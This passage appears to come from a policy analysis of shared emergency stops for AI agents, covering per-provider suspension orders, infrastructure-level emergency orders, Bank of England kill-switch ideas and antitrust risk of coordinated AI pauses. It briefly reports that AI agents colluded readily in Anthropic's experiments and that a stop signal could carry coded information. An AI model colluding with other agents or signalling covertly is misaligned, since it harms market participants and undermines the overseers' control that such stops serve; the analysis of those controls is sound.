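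One provision comes closer to a shared stop by letting the Secretary order a provider to suspend a "use pattern", which might mean bulk orders for valves by any of its customers. A provider that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the Secretary would have to order each provider separately, and each would have to pick out the valve orders from everything else its model was doing.

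Perez proposes emergency orders aimed at the infrastructure that agents share, including the companies that host models and the gateways that carry agents' requests to other systems. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire after a short time unless renewed. Everyone needed to carry out the stop would have to follow a plan made before the agents were deployed. Such a plan could bind rival operators in advance, but no legislature has adopted one.

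The Bank of England is at an earlier stage. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden proposed no rule and raised market-wide kill switches only as a question to explore in simulations. She noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is also leading the design of Britain's next retail payment system, which is meant to support payments by agents. A stop built into that system from the start would bind every firm that later connected to it, before any of them knew who would need to use it.

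### When a common stop looks like a cartel

An agreement among rivals to stop together carries a legal risk if no law backs it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including a bare agreement among competitors to limit what they produce.

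*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and its rivals stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but a company that stops has little reason to expect the others to follow. Courts might treat a formal agreement as automatically illegal. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each company contracts separately with an independent auditor, who triggers the pause.

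The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. Courts may not accept safety as an excuse. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Even a company that expected to win could face years of litigation and claims for triple damages.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints for AI development. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. By Felstead's reasoning, a binding agreement on such checkpoints would carry more legal risk than each company deciding for itself.

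Felstead's analysis concerns model development, not halting agents. A thirty-minute pause in a marketplace should be easier to defend than a months-long halt to development, because it delays orders more than it reduces them, it binds buyers as well as sellers, and the marketplace can impose it as a condition of trading without members negotiating with each other.

The risk remains because rivals could abuse a stop. For example, if several valve makers sell through one marketplace and any of them can halt trading, they could close the market whenever a cheaper competitor drives the price down and claim it was a precaution. Rivals could also use the signal to communicate. AI agents colluded readily in Anthropic's experiments, so a stop message should carry no information about prices or orders. An independent body could review each halt and publish its reasons.

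Stock exchanges have had more protection from competition law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. Marketplaces for AI agents have no such regulator. Felstead thinks a statute requiring AI developers to stop at defined danger levels would largely remove their antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he sees no sign that such a statute is imminent. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked for comments on possible new guidance about collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.
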